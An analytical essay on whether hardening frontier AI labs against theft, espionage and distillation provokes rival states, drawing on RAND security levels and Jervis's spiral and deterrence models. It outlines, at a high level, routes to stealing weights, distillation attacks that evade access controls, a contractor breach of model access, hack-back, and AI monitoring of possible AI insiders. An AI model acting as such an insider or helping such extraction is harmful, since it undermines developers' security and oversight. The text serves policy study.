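# The security dilemma in protecting AI labs

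## What AI labs are protecting, and how

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The other states then arm or compete harder, and both sides can end up worse off even though they wanted only to be safe.

The dilemma now applies to the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are usually called AI labs. They and the US government are trying to make the labs harder to steal from, spy on or sabotage, mostly with China in mind. Such measures, known together as hardening, may simply prevent theft, but a rival state may also see them as preparation for dominance, meaning a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on the others.

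### What a rival could take

The model behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a thief gains a working capability at once. The thief can run the model or adapt it by further training without spending anything on research, but still needs chips to run it. Safeguards that the developer trained into the model offer little protection after a theft. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how a research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download, for a few hundred dollars.

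Stolen weights lose value over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a thief gains a lead of months over what it could have downloaded for free. Those months could still matter a great deal. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields including AI.

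Algorithmic secrets are the methods a lab uses to make its models better or cheaper: the design of the network, the recipe for training it, and the tricks for running it efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call them "algorithmic insights", report that across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years of such progress would cut the requirement to an eighth, which would help a rival short of advanced chips, as China is.

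The same study contrasts stealing weights, which gives the thief the use of one model, with stealing a method, which can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Someone who stole the technique of training models on human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each of their own later models more usable. A training recipe is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. This requirement limits China far less than it would limit a criminal gang, because China has capable engineers and large companies.

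Secrets of this kind are also hard to secure. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

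Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in or a copy of its weights. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic defines a "distillation attack" more narrowly, as the unauthorised, systematic extraction of a model's outputs to train a separate model, by getting around controls such as regional access restrictions (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*). In September 2026 US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

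A distiller gets only part of the original model's ability and needs a decent model of its own to start from, but the gain can still be real. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's document of the same name, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and yields a real improvement on tests of coding, offensive hacking or biology. Anthropic now paraphrases parts of what its model writes while working, so that a distiller has less to learn from. When it trained other models on the altered transcripts, they gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion.

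The three routes can partly substitute for one another, which makes it harder to judge any single defence. Anthropic expects that as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

### Five kinds of hardening

The most direct kind of hardening is to put technical controls on the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten, including a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The speed limit works because the weight file is so big. For example, a two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but six months at one megabit per second, and somebody would probably notice in that time. The limit doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit on one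 page.

Counterintelligence and staff vetting are meant to protect labs from spies and insiders. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA as foreign spies target the labs (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*) would go much further. He wants federal vetting and security clearances for staff who work on the highest-risk models, and would classify those models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Companies are also increasing internal surveillance. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

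A lab can also restrict who may use a model. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic offered its Mythos 5 model in August 2026 by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The public got Fable 5, which has identical weights but stricter filters on what it will answer. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. The restriction also prevents people without an invitation from using or distilling the less restricted version.

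Working with the state gives companies help they cannot buy, such as classified threat intelligence. Frontier labs, government partners and security experts spent several months on the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for withstanding attacks by the most capable states. Labs also help the state. Anthropic supplies the US government with Claude Gov, a version of its model that refuses fewer national security requests and runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it did not monitor how cleared users used the model. Claude Gov does not protect weights from theft, but foreign observers see a single relationship between the company and the security services, and have little means of telling which parts of it are protective.

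The fifth kind is hack-back, which means entering or disrupting an attacker's computers in response to an intrusion. Suppose a lab traced a stolen copy of its weights to a server abroad, broke into that server and erased the file. The lab would regard this as recovering its property, but the server's owner would see a foreign intrusion. If the owner were a government, it might well see an American attack.

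### RAND's five security levels

Debate about how much hardening is enough mostly uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report ranks the levels by the attacker each should stop. It also identifies 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each. The count of 38 comes from a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a co-author's company. The table follows Ladish's 2024 explanation.

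| Level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts | An amateur trying basic attacks |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals | Ransomware, mass phishing |
| SL3 | Well-resourced groups with no state behind them | Lapsus$, which tricked its way into the chip designer Nvidia |
| SL4 | Most moderately resourced state operations | A weaker state, or a strong one with higher priorities elsewhere |
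| SL5 | The most capable states, with the lab as a priority target | A sustained campaign by a top intelligence service |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends as much on the attacker's motivation as on its skill. Ladish gave the example of a lab at SL4 that might be safe from China if it were 400th on China's list of targets, but thought it realistic to expect the leading AI companies to be near the top.

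SL5 is expensive. Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research might take five years, and guessed, without much confidence, that the work would consume a third of an AI company's budget. A firm that paid for this alone would put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, which is one reason proposals for SL5 tend to involve public money or a public mandate. IFP, a Washington think tank, published one such proposal, for a national "sprint" towards SL5, in its collection *The Launch Sequence*.

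RAND has since built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect its top two levels to disrupt daily work more than the corresponding levels for weights, because the secrets are spread across so many people. Those levels could require isolated facilities with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and who they communicate with. Labs might need government help with some of these measures. A lab that thought its weights were the more likely target could reasonably protect them at the fourth level and its algorithmic secrets at the second.

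### How well protected the labs are

In early 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. The best recent evidence puts the leading labs near SL3. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 on security assessments that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

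Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterised the assessments, objecting that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That is a fair reason to doubt whether a lab is slightly above or slightly below SL3, but it doesn't affect the larger point, which Anthropic concedes. In its February report, Anthropic excluded from the goals of its protections state programmes that specifically target the company and sophisticated insiders, a term it applies to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In its August report, it kept those exclusions and added that no frontier developer, itself included, yet meets the higher bar.

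Less is public about Google DeepMind. Its safety framework refers to RAND's security levels 2 to 4, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, noted that the framework does not specify the measures for each level. Google expects those measures to change too much to specify in advance. The framework therefore indicates what the company intends, but outsiders cannot use it to determine which level the company has reached.

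Incidents support the modest ratings. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was then on limited release. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the access. They never reached the weights, but getting past the limits on who could use the model did not require a foreign intelligence service.

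Stronger protection is coming slowly. Anthropic has set a target of July 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the internet were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under such conditions, largely to learn how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype did not include equally strict physical security. Rosen's remarks in Mehta's account also suggest that isolation, tighter control of suppliers and restricted access for employees could slow model development.

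### What a rival would see

No leading lab has shown that it can keep out a determined state. A rival watching American efforts to secure AI labs is for now responding mainly to plans, hires and partnerships, and has to guess their purpose.

The five kinds of protection would probably not worry a rival state equally. Securing the weights gives the lab no new means of attack, but a state that had counted on stealing them to keep up would have reason to mind. Vetting staff and recruiting from the intelligence services make a company look more like an arm of the government. Restricted access leaves the rival unsure what the leader's best models can do, when it may already suspect the worst. Partnership with the state can put those models to work on secret networks. Hack-back is the most threatening, because the skills that let a lab erase a stolen file on a foreign server would also let it attack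 that server unprovoked.

Some of these measures might lead a rival state that fears falling behind to compete harder than it otherwise would. Whether a measure has this effect depends partly on the measure itself and partly on whether the rival mainly wants to be safe or would seek the lead however its competitor behaved.

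## The spiral and deterrence models

A state that only wants to be safe and a state that wants to expand may react in opposite ways to the same measure. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this difference in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), whose third chapter contrasts two models of how states come into conflict.

In the spiral model, both sides are security seekers who want to keep what they have and arm only out of fear. When one side arms, the other arms in response, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Threats therefore make things worse. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of lecture notes on Jervis's chapter, describes how a state that makes threats expects the other side to behave better. When the other side behaves worse, the state decides that its threats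 were too mild and makes stronger ones. Concessions work better in this model because they reduce the other side's fear.

In the deterrence model, the adversary is a greedy state, one that would expand even if it felt safe. It knows that the other side has no plans to attack, so the other side's weapons don't frighten it, and it watches for signs of weakness. Firmness stops it, but if the other side makes a concession, the adversary learns that threats work and makes new demands. It may also stop believing the other side's warnings and end up in a war it didn't intend because it ignored a serious one.

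The usual example of a spiral is Europe before 1914. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, judged this half correct. Germany did intend its fleet as a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

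The 1930s are the usual example for the deterrence model. Britain and France let Hitler rearm and take territory, hoping to satisfy him, and as late as the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) acknowledges that neither this case nor that of 1914 fits its model perfectly. Hitler would have gone to war even if he had read his opponents correctly, because neither side would have made the concessions that peace required. Germany in 1914 might have been a threat to its neighbours even if it had no wish to dominate them.

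### Applying the wrong remedy

The two models lead to opposite advice, and following either model's advice is disastrous if the other model is correct. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, assumed that Hitler had limited grievances and tried to meet them. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the existing order, but Hitler's Germany did not accept it, and Jervis wrote that the policy "helped destroy Europe".

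American leaders made the opposite mistake in Korea in 1950. As their troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

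Acheson had shown the same confidence a year earlier, when the Senate considered the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars and would-be burglars. Acheson agreed, and suggested answering any country that objected with the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis pointed out that a state which is sure its measures threaten nobody will treat every objection as proof of aggression. People securing an AI lab may be tempted to reason as Acheson did, since it seems that only a thief could object to better security.

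Escalation alone doesn't show which model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, until the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis argued that the exchange of threats, though it looks like a spiral, mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan succeed. If China stepped up its AI effort after each new American security measure, either model could likewise explain the pattern.

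Jervis came to see the argument between supporters of the two models as mostly a disagreement about what a particular state wants, which is often very hard to find out. In *How I Got Here*, Jervis (2020) recalled that he began work on the models with a strong bias towards deterrence and gradually gained sympathy for the spiral model. More than forty years after the book appeared, he wrote that his conclusions about the Cold War "remain fluid". American officials are therefore unlikely to settle soon which model fits China. In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) explains why the choice matters to them. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages and communicate resolve, but with an insecure state, policymakers have to take the security dilemma into account.

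In his 1976 book, Jervis advises people in this position to ask themselves what behaviour by the adversary they would accept as evidence against their view of it, and to estimate how the adversary will respond if that view is wrong (quoted in Domsalla, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*). By this test, a good security measure for an AI lab would stop a greedy state from stealing without frightening a security seeker. Whether such measures exist depends on conditions that Jervis worked out two years later.

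### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The 1978 article explains why states that mean well can still fail to cooperate. It uses two simple games in which each player either cooperates, for example by staying disarmed, or defects, for example by arming.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a worse but certain meal, and the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player's favourite outcome is to take advantage of a partner who cooperates. The table ranks the outcomes for one player, from first choice to last.

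| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1st | 2nd |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 2nd | 1st |
| Both defect | 3rd | 3rd |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 4th | 4th |

A player who plays the prisoner's dilemma only once should defect, whatever the other player does. Cooperation becomes possible if the game repeats indefinitely, because each player can then make its cooperation depend on the other's.

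The stag hunt is in a way more troubling, because everyone wants the same thing and may still not get it. If a hunter's first choice is worth four points, the second three, the third two and the last one, the hunter should stay at the post only if the chance that the other hunter stays is above 50%. If the hunter is starving, so that the worst outcome is worth minus five points, that threshold rises to 87.5%, although both hunters still like stag best.

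Jervis concluded that the main driver of the security dilemma is fear of the worst outcome, in which a state cooperates while the other side defects. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. A government that believes falling behind in AI could be fatal will feel that it cannot wait, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

Officials also tend to judge their own measures more kindly than a rival's. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It said that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, while Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built railways, the effects would cancel out. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility of neither country building.

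### Four worlds

Two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offense-defense balance, which is whether attacking or defending achieves more for the same effort. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, each reply in an arms race can be smaller than the step that prompted it, and the race dies down. The second is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that nobody wanted.

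The other variable is distinguishability, or whether an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Fortifications are the clearest defensive measure because they cannot move into enemy territory. When observers can see the difference, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. States that seek only security can then identify one another, and aggressors reveal themselves when they start to acquire the means of attack.

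Combining the two variables produces four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive measures** | First world: doubly dangerous. Security seekers have to behave like aggressors. | Second world: the dilemma exists, but states can often all be reasonably safe. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Third world: no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Aggressors give warning. | Fourth world: doubly stable. |

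Jervis thought the second world came closest to most of history. But leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. Europe before 1914 resembled the first world because its leaders believed that attack had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored defense. Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, they would have been living in the fourth world, and nobody would have had a reason to strike first in the summer of 1914.

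Scholars still debate how bad an offensive advantage is. A large body of earlier work suggests that it leads to worse outcomes, and Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, asks whether it necessarily does.

### Where lab security falls

AI labs are hard to place in this scheme because they are involved in two contests, one over their secrets and the other over what a state could do with those secrets.

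Attackers trying to steal secrets have the advantage for now, because protection against a determined state is weak and expensive. Protective measures are fairly easy to recognise as defensive. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave one building can't be used to break into another. Jervis gave bars on windows as an example of security that harms no one, and he classed the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive. By this reasoning, lab security belongs in the third of Jervis's four worlds, where there is no security dilemma but theft is possible. Better protection would move it towards the fourth, where defence also has the advantage.

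A rival that worries about the protected model itself will see a more dangerous situation. The same weights can be used to find software flaws in order to repair them or to exploit them. Offensive and defensive uses look much alike from outside, and it isn't clear which of them advanced AI will favour overall, so the contest belongs in the first world or the second.

The two contests affect each other, because a purely defensive measure can shield an aggressor. Criminals can wear bulletproof vests, and Hitler built a line of forts, as France did. In 1936 the German Foreign Minister predicted that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would "feel very differently about their foreign policies", because the forts would make it harder for France to help its allies in the east. Missile defence later raised a similar fear, that a state safe from retaliation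 would be freer to attack. A rival that relied on stolen secrets to keep up with American AI could object to tighter security at American labs for much the same reason.

Foreign observers could count forts, but a lab that guards its secrets well also hides the evidence of what it is building. Stronger security can therefore make it harder for a rival to judge what the security is for.

People may agree entirely about what a lab's security measures are but disagree about whether they are harmless or threatening, because some focus on the theft the measures prevent and others on the power they protect. The concern about power carries more weight when the lab has a large lead or also works for the armed forces. It carries little weight when a rival could soon build or download something nearly as good.

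### Adversaries who are both greedy and afraid

A weakness of both of Jervis's models is that the adversary has only one motive. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) asked separately whether an adversary is greedy and whether it is insecure. The spiral model covers states that are insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model covers states that are greedy but not insecure. Glaser considered states that are both greedy and insecure the most important type the models overlook.

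Such a state is hard to deal with, since threats can increase its fear and concessions can encourage its greed. It is also hard to recognise, because evidence that a state wants to expand doesn't show why. Glaser noted that historians do not refute the spiral model by proving that Germany wanted to expand in 1914. They would also have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war.

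The natural policy towards a state with both motives is to deny it gains while adding as little as possible to its fear. This usually favours defensive measures over offensive ones, and advocates of non-offensive defense have based a military posture on that idea. Security measures that only prevent theft seem to suit this purpose well, unless the rival fears the technology they protect.

The MIT notes add a practical reason to deny gains. A concession is more dangerous if it gives the other side the means to take more later, as algorithmic secrets could. But the notes also point out that some aggressors don't know they are aggressors. Such a state is less likely to read a concession as weakness, so conciliation may be safer than threats.

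Glaser also argued that a security measure can have political effects without changing anyone's opinion, by shifting the balance of power inside the rival's government. Suppose some officials in Beijing already wanted a crash programme in AI and others thought it too expensive. News that American labs were tightening their security could help the first group win the budget argument, even if neither group thought any worse of American intentions.

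### What a lock reveals about intentions

In the simplest account of a spiral, a state that cannot tell what its rival's motives are assumes the worst. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objected that this is bad logic. If greedy states and security seekers are equally likely to take a measure, seeing a rival take it should not change a rational observer's opinion of that rival's motives. The observer has new reason for suspicion only if greedy states are more likely to take it.

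An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side is greedy. The other side then puts locks on its AI labs, as 95% of greedy states and 90% of security seekers would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the rival's new estimate:

0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 31%

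The estimate hardly moves, because nearly everyone locks up valuable things. Now suppose that the other side bundles the locks with offensive measures, such as a unit that breaks into foreign computers. In this case, 90% of greedy states would adopt the bundle, but only 30% of security seekers:

0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 56%

The rival now thinks that the other side is more likely greedy than not. The locks contributed almost nothing to this change.

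Restraint can be informative in the same way. If the other side could have adopted the bundle and visibly declined, the rival's estimate would fall to about 6%, since only 10% of greedy states would decline but 70% of security seekers would. Declining is then a costly signal, an act that shows benign intent because a hostile state would lose too much by doing it. The signal works only if hostile states cannot fake it. Suppose 10% of greedy states really decline and another 50% pretend to, while building the offensive unit in secret. The rival would then see 60% of greedy states appear to decline, and its estimate would fall only to about 27%.

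Leaving the labs unsecured would be a worse signal. With the same invented numbers, it would lower the estimate to about 18%, and it would expose the labs to every thief, including those with no connection to the rival.

States have sometimes exchanged costly signals. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's smaller fleet could not defeat the American one far from home, and the unprotected American bases made an attack on Japan harder. A state planning to attack the other would have given up much more by signing than a state that was not.

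Examples like this support an objection to the idea of a security dilemma. If security seekers can prove that they only want security, they should be able to recognise each other and stop competing, so a lasting rivalry probably involves a greedy state. Randall Schweller similarly argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists, because other states' fear is then justified. Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that security seekers can usually identify themselves through signals that a greedy state would not send.

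The Cold War only partly supports the objection, because governments often failed to notice such signals. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland, and in 1955 it signed a treaty that ended the occupation of Austria. According to Jervis, neither step made much impression on American leaders. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut the armed forces in the mid-1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw a threatening motive in the cuts. A signal also cannot guarantee what the next government will want, and a state that believes one mistake would be fatal may not dare to send one.

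Kydd also showed how rational states can fall into a spiral. The political scientist James Fearon describes a central question in this work as whether arming reveals what a state privately wants. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the danger comes from what each side thinks the other knows. If China is a security seeker and thinks that the United States may already know this, American arms look less like a product of fear and more like one of greed. Glaser observed that China would only have to think it possible that the Americans felt safe.

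This effect should be small for plain locks. A lab needs protection from criminals, disgruntled employees and several foreign governments, so it has good reasons to install locks even if it completely trusts a particular rival. But the rival could overlook those reasons. If it wrongly assumed that only 30% of security seekers would install locks, the locks would raise its estimate of the probability that the lab is greedy from 30% to 58%, slightly more than the offensive bundle did.

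Jervis judged that, on balance, states are more likely to overestimate the hostility of others than to underestimate it. One reason is that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume everyone else knows it too, so they fail to see why others might arm out of fear. Threatening acts, such as deploying a new weapon, also attract more attention than restraint, which often goes unnoticed. For example, news that a government has set up a hacking unit will spread further than news that it has decided against one.

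Plain locks reveal very little about intent. A rival alarmed by them must be reacting to what they make possible, such as a lead it can no longer reduce by theft, or interpreting them with a bias. Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals caused by the security dilemma itself from spirals caused by misperception, because they have different solutions. Better information might calm a rival that has misread the locks, but it will not help much if the rival understands them and fears what the other side will do while protected by them.

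## The case that hardening labs provokes rivals

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think that better security at the labs could make the competition worse. Their argument can hold even if the rival understands the security measures perfectly, because the measures change how much each side would gain by coming first and lose by coming second.

The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues most plainly that securing model weights could encourage a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If the loser of the race can steal the weights, the winner "won't actually have a lead for long", and the loser will soon have AGI too. Secure weights prolong the winner's lead, which makes winning more valuable and losing worse. The post presents this as a plausible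 side effect and doesn't claim that it outweighs the benefits of security.

In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Peter Jordan suspects that each step towards making models impossible to steal makes racing more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI "could essentially dominate everyone else", so the incentive to race would be huge.

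The full case adds the rival's fears and the leader's reaction to them. It has five links:

1. Better security makes the leader's advantage last.
2. The follower loses copying as insurance against falling behind.
3. Secrecy hides both what the leader has built and what it intends, so the follower assumes the worst.
4. The follower races, spies harder and locks its own labs.
5. The leader takes this response as proof of hostility and hardens further.

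Suppose a state is a year behind the leader in AI but could steal the leader's best model within a month of its completion. Its government needs to plan for being a month behind, which it might tolerate. Once the leader secures its labs, the government has to plan for being a year behind. It also can no longer test the leader's models, so it has to guess what they can do, and cautious planners guess high. If two equally advanced states each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead, each may spend heavily against that possibility, and each will notice the other's spending.

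### The premise that AI could bring dominance

The argument rests on the premise that coming second in AI could mean being dominated, not just losing money. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman describe what domination would require. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that its owner no longer feared retaliation. They assume all this for the sake of argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes it, but in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) he draws the opposite conclusion, that the labs need far stronger security.

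Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first is enough to dominate a rival. If AI improves step by step, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In their table of payoffs, each state gets 3 if both hold back, but a state that races alone gets 4, so it does better to race if its rival holds back. To allow for the chance that racing doesn't bring dominance, they lower the 4 to a 3, and the state no longer gains by racing alone.

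Leads in AI have often been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. People still disagree about how secure the American lead is. Pukar Hamal, an AI executive quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), thinks China lacks the advanced chips and data needed to compete at the frontier.

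If leads are short, or if AI spreads through the world economy as earlier technologies did, a follower has much less to fear and the provocation argument weakens. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect short leads partly because they think a state is unlikely to get far ahead while a skilled competitor can steal its weights. Whether short leads make better security harmless therefore depends on how much followers rely on copying to catch up. Better security will change little if Chinese labs keep up mainly through their own research and published methods, but it could produce the lasting lead that China fears if they rely on copying.

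A short lead could also matter more if AI speeds up research. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it likely that the world will see a century of technological progress in a decade if AI development continues unrestrained. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead now.

### When spying works and when it fails

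Katzke and Futerman argue that security would pose a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. Rivals may keep pace if their espionage works, but if it fails, "the project may precipitate military intervention", because a rival that can't keep up may attack before the project succeeds. They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. They also note that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

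They conclude that both states should hold back, and they describe the choice as a trust dilemma, which is the stag hunt under another name. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, a state should do the same when:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

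An 11% chance that the other state will show restraint is enough to make restraint the better choice. The numbers are only illustrative, and this result assumes that being left behind is barely worse than a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −30 rather than 0, a state would need to be about 79% sure of the other's restraint. If hardening the leader's labs makes being left behind worse, it raises this threshold.

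Tighter security at labs can also make it harder to build the trust that restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without seeing enough to threaten security. A lab built to exclude all outsiders is hard to inspect. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because the data centres it would need are too big to hide.

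### A model of when states prefer to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when it would be in a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Loss of control over the AI costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. Each state also has a safety level, s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, since racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. State i, facing rival j, can expect:

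P(win) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(lose) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Racing raises a state's chance of winning. In one of the paper's main settings, it raises that chance from 50% to 82% when an equally capable rival pauses. The table applies the formula to four cases and shows what each choice is worth if the rival pauses.

| Case | Pausing | Racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, C = 1, loser keeps half the prize | 0.75 | 0.66 | Pause |
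| Equal states, C = 1, loser gets nothing | 0.50 | 0.57 | Race |
| Equal states, C = 2, loser gets nothing | 0.50 | 0.45 | Pause |
| Follower with a 12% chance if both pause, C = 2, loser gets nothing | 0.12 | 0.21 | Race |

States are more willing to pause when they fear losing control, when the loser keeps a good share of the benefits, and when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Depending on these conditions, both states pause, both race, each does whatever it expects the other to do, or the leader pauses while the follower races.

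Roussel and colleagues don't include security measures in their model, but W covers benefits that spill over to the loser, and a copied AI model could be one of them. The first two rows show how security measures could provoke a race. Two equal states that trust each other will pause if copying gives the loser half the prize, but they will race if security measures reduce the loser's share to nothing, even though neither state has become greedier.

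Security could also preserve the gap between the two states. The follower in the last row races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. With the same numbers, the leader prefers to pause even if the follower races, because it will probably win anyway. Security that preserves a large lead could therefore provoke the follower to race and make the leader more willing to pause.

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when the states are neck and neck, so the model does not imply that theft would bring calm by keeping the two sides close. An article on the national security website Lawfare argues that the two countries should race less if they are neck and neck. That may be good advice, but the model suggests that governments near parity will find it hard to follow.

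### Racing and hardening are different things

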